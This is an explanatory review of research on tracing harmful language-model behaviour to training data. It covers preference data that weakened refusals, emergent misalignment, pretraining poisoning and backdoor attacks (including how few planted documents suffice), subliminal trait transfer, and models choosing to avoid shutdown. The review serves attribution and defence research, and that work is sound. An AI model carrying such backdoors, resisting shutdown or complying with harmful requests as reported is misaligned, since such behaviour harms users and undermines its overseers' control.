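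Goodfire later found that preference training on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train newer OLMo models, also weakened a model's resistance to certain harmful requests. Ai2, which develops OLMo, says Goodfire's newer method predicts before the full training run which behaviors preference training will strengthen.

These methods work best when the investigator already knows which behavior to look for. Goodfire also grouped ordinary user prompts according to the training pairs that matched the changes in the model's answers. In one group, the model complied more with harmful requests, but the researchers do not say that the method would have found the formatting trick on its own.

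### When filtering does no better than chance

In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee report much less success tracing broader behaviors. They fine-tuned the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developer's data. They studied seven behaviors, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples with probes, activation differences, EK-FAC and a language-model judge. Except for refusal, removing the top 10% or 25% generally worked no better than removing the same number at random.

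Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not make the model validate feelings less often. The researchers also removed all bold formatting from the training data, and the model still used bold just as often. Poor ranking cannot explain the second result, because removing the bold formatting did not involve ranking.

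They first checked their methods on a dataset of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. The table shows the results of removing half the data with each method.

| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
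| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The check shows that several of the methods can find obviously bad examples, but it was much easier than the main test because half the data was bad and the researchers removed as many examples as there were bad ones. EK-FAC did worse than its success in the bad-advice study would suggest, possibly because Paulo and colleagues contrasted good and bad answers to the same question, which removes much of the irrelevant influence.

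### Why some behaviors resist filtering

Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the broad habits were already present in the mid-trained model as part of an assistant persona, and that fine-tuning only brought that persona out. Mid-training had included instructions and worked reasoning. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, all the habits appeared except refusal, though bold text and validating feelings were less common. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a model without mid-training, especially for validating feelings.

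The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because emergent misalignment also seems to depend on something present in the model before fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues describe the persona features involved as coming from pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations from before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterward. Filtering can still remove emergent misalignment.

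The share of training examples that push the model toward the behavior may matter more. Almost any helpful answer could teach a model to act like an assistant, so the habits that come with that role would survive the removal of any 10% of the data. But only bad examples push it toward a harmful persona, and it learns to refuse mainly from examples with harmful requests. Two results fit this explanation. Refusal returned when Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data, and in Goodfire's case, compliance with harmful requests came largely from an identifiable set of pairs. None of these studies tests the idea directly by varying the share of examples that teach a behavior.

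The negative results have limits. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98% for the developer's finished model and 14.5% for the mid-trained one. Some of the apparent change in habits therefore came from the model learning to answer at all, which filtering for a particular habit would not undo. One filter that seemed to reduce references to ethical theories had produced a model that was poor at every behavior. The training answers may also have passed on traits of the model that wrote them without visibly showing those traits, and no filter based on content could prevent this.

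### Fine-tuning for more epochs

No study seems to have varied the number of fine-tuning epochs and measured how well investigators can trace harmful behavior to training examples. The main experiments in the Concept Influence and bad-advice studies used a single epoch, and neither study reports the generalization gap.

The closest test comes from Paulo and colleagues, who repeated the examples left after filtering to keep the number of updates constant. With 20% of the data removed, the model made about 1.25 passes over the rest, and the results barely changed. With only 1% kept, it made about 100 passes. Training on the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while training on the least influential 1% barely increased misalignment. Rankings from a one-epoch model can therefore remain useful for predicting the effects of training with many more passes.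 But the experiment changed the examples along with the number of passes, and the researchers did not compute new rankings for the models trained on repeated data.

Schreiber and Goldstein varied the length of fine-tuning, but only within one epoch, and they did not attribute behavior to training examples. Among the runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after about 39% of the learning. Repeated passes cannot explain the late misalignment, because every example was new to the model. The timing also does not show that the later examples were worse, since other examples would have come last in a different order.

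Training for more epochs could make tracing easier or harder. Repeating an example strengthens its effect on how the model predicts that example, but a broad behavior may depend on thousands of interchangeable examples. Gradients also shrink as the model fits its training data more closely, which can distort influence estimates. To test the effect of training duration directly, researchers could fine-tune models on the same bad advice for one, two, four and eight epochs and measure each model's generalization gap on held-out advice. They would then rank the training examples by estimated influence separately for each model, remove the top examples and retrain for the same number of epochs.

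## Tracing harmful behavior to pretraining and reinforcement learning data

A pretraining corpus is thousands of times larger than a fine-tuning dataset, and one retraining run can take tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Researchers therefore usually add or remove a known body of text and see how the model changes, instead of starting from a behavior and testing suspected sources one by one. Tracing works best when a small group of documents caused the behavior. It is harder when the cause is spread over millions of documents, and harder still when the model generated its own training data.

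### Planted documents

In a backdoor attack, someone plants documents in the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers attack their own models this way to measure the risk. The experiments also help them study attribution, because they know which documents caused the behavior.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens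 and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. The planted behaviors were simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more documents.

### Why a rare trigger keeps the cause concentrated

The formula behind SOURCE, the approximation to unrolled differentiation, suggests why the number of documents matters more than their share. Suppose k of n documents contain the trigger, and one direction in parameter space affects only what the model does after the trigger. The other documents have no gradient or curvature in that direction, so the average curvature is kc/n, where c is the curvature from one planted document. One pass in batches of B documents takes n/B steps. Putting these values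 into the formula and adding up the k planted documents gives a total shift proportional to

1 − e^(−ηkc/B)

where η is the learning rate. The size of the dataset, n, has canceled out. A larger dataset makes planted documents rarer in each batch but adds more batches, and the extra documents do nothing to reverse the shift. For a behavior that every document affects, the curvature does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the combined effect of k documents falls roughly in proportion to k/n.

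If ηc/B were 0.01, 100 planted documents would produce 63% of the largest possible shift and 250 would produce 92%. As with duplicate records, the documents matter much more as a group than individually. Removing all 250 would eliminate the shift, but removing one would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In real networks, however, training on ordinary text can change the same parameters. When Souly and colleagues planted a different behavior in a Pythia model and then continued training on clean text, the behavior slowly weakened.

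### Whether planted behavior survives later training

Traces of single documents and some planted behaviors can survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three were still measurable after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the simplest survived even when planted text made up 0.001% of the data. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

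Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a computer-using agent's harmful action through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent took the action in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. With one trigger, the final success rate was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. With another trigger, the rates were 2%, 4% and 11%. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the increase cannot be due to differences in the amount of clean text. Models trained without the planted text never took the action, which is strong evidence that the planted text caused it.

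The success rate was low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives instructions. It jumped after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. An investigator comparing checkpoints would see the behavior appear during fine-tuning and might wrongly blame the fine-tuning data.

### What attribution methods recover in these tests

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting examples in the training data and checking whether the method finds them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5% were planted. Ordinary gradient methods did poorly because the clean and planted examples were similar, but a method based on the gradients of the model's internal representations reached nearly 100% precision. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports a test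 on a classifier with 1% of its training examples altered. Influence-based methods did poorly, while a simple comparison of internal representations ranked the examples about as well as any method tested. Some failures may come from measuring the wrong output, as in the trigger experiment by Li and colleagues.

Finding planted documents in a pretraining corpus would be much harder. If ordinary documents are about as long as the planted ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 150 million documents. A method that wrongly flagged one document in 10,000 would flag about 15,000 ordinary documents, compared with only 250 planted ones. An investigator who knows the trigger can start with a text search, which could shorten the list considerably if the trigger is rare. An investigator who doesn't know it may never see the behavior in testing, and so would have nothing to trace.

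### Toxicity

Toxic language comes from many parts of the web. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began with the standard approach to tracing it. They trained a 160-million-parameter model for four epochs on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example contributed to a set of toxic completions. They removed the most influential examples and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised the loss on unseen text by about 0.19 nats per token.

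A plain toxicity classifier worked better. Replacing the documents it flagged with clean text lowered the model's average worst-case toxicity score by 39%, from 0.56 to 0.34. This was a best case, because the researchers used the same classifier to measure toxicity.

Coalson and colleagues give two reasons the standard method failed. Many influential documents were full of common words and punctuation, which help a model predict any text, toxic or not. A single score for a long document can also hide a short toxic passage. Their method, IF-Guide, therefore scores each token by subtracting its influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones. It selects up to 2% of the training tokens, mostly from documents with many high-scoring tokens, and penalizes the model during training for assigning them high probability.

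This penalty lowered the toxicity score to 0.10. It also raised loss by about 0.04 nats per token for the smallest model and 0.17 for a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Using a model of a different size to choose the tokens changed the result little, which allows the method to use less compute. But the penalty actively teaches the model to avoid toxic language, much as swapping preference pairs taught OLMo to refuse, so the improvement does not show that the selected tokens caused most of the original toxicity. The earlier removal test is more informative about causes, and it suggests either that the rankings were poor or that the remaining text could still teach the behavior.

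### Dangerous knowledge

Instead of ranking documents, researchers can remove a whole category and train again without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and measured what the models knew using a public benchmark of related but harmless questions. Their stricter filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents.

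The filtered models did much worse on the benchmark, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They were also resistant to learning the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. By contrast, a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. This difference supports the causal claim, because if the filtered models had learned the material from other documents and it just did not appear in their outputs, a little fine-tuning should have brought it back.

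The experiment shows that the removed documents were necessary as a group, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. The filter was designed to remove more than it needed to, so many of the documents may have contributed nothing.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in results from a search tool. An investigator therefore has to check whether the prompt contained the information before tracing a dangerous answer to training data.

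### Text about misbehaving AI

Models may also learn to misbehave from stories and articles in which AI systems misbehave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They removed text about AI, using a filter that flagged about 9% of pretraining documents, or added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the tokens. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

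| Pretraining data | Scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the synthetic documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Adding them made no difference on those other scenarios. Random choice would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model moved closer to choosing at random rather than became more hostile. Filtering gives better evidence, but the filter also removed neutral and favorable text about AI. The reported uncertainty covers variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs, each of which took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

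All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with added text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behavior early on may make it easier for post-training to remove. The same documents can therefore appear harmful or helpful depending on whether the model is tested before or after post-training.

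Removing a category of training documents can test where a property came from only if particular documents carry that property. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a model may instead build a property by combining things it learned separately, and then no filter can isolate the source. For example, a model could learn to resist shutdown from text about people who cling to power, without reading anything about AI.

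### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Content filters also work only if harmful data looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) found that gradients could identify fine-tuning examples that look benign but weaken a model's safety. In subliminal learning, a person reading the data would find nothing related to the trait the model learns from it.

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", usually another copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

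Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in open models. In LoRA fine-tuning, it was strongest when the added parameters were of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, a student model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. With a different prompt, the rate was below 1%, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. An investigator who tested the model with a different system prompt could easily miss such a trait.

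The title's claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models fine-tuned through a service that does not disclose its training method. The open-model experiments used preferences for animals, trees and bands, so they do not show how easily dangerous traits would spread.

Naming a source for the trait is awkward because the numbers carry it only because of the teacher's instruction. The relevant comparison is with numbers the same teacher generates without that instruction, and removing one sequence would change almost nothing. Locating the signal is still possible. Nief and colleagues cite work in which masking the tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differed eliminated the effect. This masking requires access to the teacher, so developers who train on synthetic data should record which model generated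 it and with what instructions.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods of preventing subliminal learning require knowing the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire a trait related to the teacher's but not the same.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own responses, or rollouts. A harmful behavior might come from the prompts, a badly designed reward, or a response that happened to earn a high reward. Nautiyal (2026) reports in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* that Jørgenvåg and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewards can amplify emergent misalignment.

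Nautiyal tested whether gradient methods can identify the rollouts that taught a behavior. The test, called BehaviorTrace, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a common training method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model generates a group of four responses, and training weights each response by

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

The planted behavior was to answer one made-up word with another. A short round of supervised fine-tuning taught the model the association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the responses were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained the target word. The responses that received the bonus were the known causes.

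To check that the rewarded rollouts caused the behavior, Nautiyal used earlier runs with a similar design, in which the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random rollouts instead made no difference. Each rate came from only 20 test prompts, so a 15-point drop is a difference of three answers.

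The table compares two ways of ranking rollouts in the three main runs. One uses the similarity between a rollout's gradient and the gradient of the behavior, and the other uses only the size of the rollout's gradient. The first three rows give the share of top-ranked rollouts that were known causes. The last two rows show how well each score separated responses with the target word from responses without it, after adjusting for fluency.

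| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known causes found, by similarity | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Known causes found, by size | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Known causes expected by chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| AUC, by similarity | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| AUC, by size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The methods found over four times as many causes as chance, but gradient size did just as well. This follows from how the advantage is calculated. If the rewards in a group are 0, 0, 0 and 8, the last response has an advantage of 1.73, as it would if its reward were 1. If all four rewards are equal, the group has no effect on the model. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps that included it tended to have larger gradients. The methods were mostly separating steps that changed the model from steps that did not. Among the early steps that did change it, every method was close to chance. The researcher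 had recorded only one gradient per step, so no method could have distinguished the rollouts within a step.

The AUCs come from a second test, which used a separate gradient for each response. The training logs held only hashes, short codes that cannot be turned back into text, so Nautiyal had to generate new responses from a checkpoint at step 100. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained the target word, so a response without it was unusual. Ranking responses by their probability under the model worked at least as well as the gradient methods. With an adjustment for probability, neither similarity nor size worked in all three runs. Generating another set of responses from the same checkpoint in run 2 lowered the AUC for similarity from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

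Only the target word gave a consistent signal. In all three runs, its gradient partly matched the behavior's gradient when Nautiyal measured the behavior in real responses, with a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30. In a long response, the gradients of the other tokens probably obscure this match. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, as it did for toxicity. It is unclear whether this would help with a behavior such as flattery, which has no single telltale word.

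The study is good evidence that an attribution result can look convincing for the wrong reasons. But it covers one small model, one training method and one artificial behavior that a text search could find immediately, so it is only weak evidence that tracing is impossible in reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a more modest use of attribution, discarding rollouts whose gradients seem unhelpful for a set of preferred answers. Such a filter can improve training without identifying what caused any particular behavior.

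### What an investigator must show before naming a source

An investigator first needs the training data and the checkpoints. For synthetic data, they also need the model and instructions that produced it, and for reinforcement learning, the full text and reward of every rollout. Without these records, they can show that a document resembles a behavior, or perhaps that it was in the training set, but not that it caused the behavior.

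A claim that a document influenced the model's behavior must also specify the counterfactual, because Li and colleagues show that removing an example and giving it extra weight can produce different rankings even when both calculations are exact. A usable claim would be that the model would comply with a certain class of requests less often if developers removed certain documents before pretraining and repeated every later stage. In reinforcement learning, the investigator must also say whether the later rollouts stay fixed or the altered model generates new ones, because an early change can affect everything the model writes afterward.

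The best test is to remove the suspected group, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing a random group of the same size. For pretraining, resuming from a saved checkpoint without the suspected documents takes less compute. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. But resuming late cannot undo what the model learned from the suspected documents earlier. If removing a group has no effect, it may still have contributed, since other documents may have taught the model the same thing.

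Finally, the investigator should report how often the method identifies a source when it shouldn't. One way to measure this is to run the whole procedure on a model trained without the suspected documents. The comparison must allow for chance differences between training runs. In BehaviorTrace, three runs with identical settings showed the planted behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With that much variation, an investigator would need about a dozen runs with the suspected data and a dozen without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Matching the random seeds might reduce the number. Few organizations could afford to repeat a large pretraining run that often, so most claims about pretraining data will be based on a single comparison or on smaller models.
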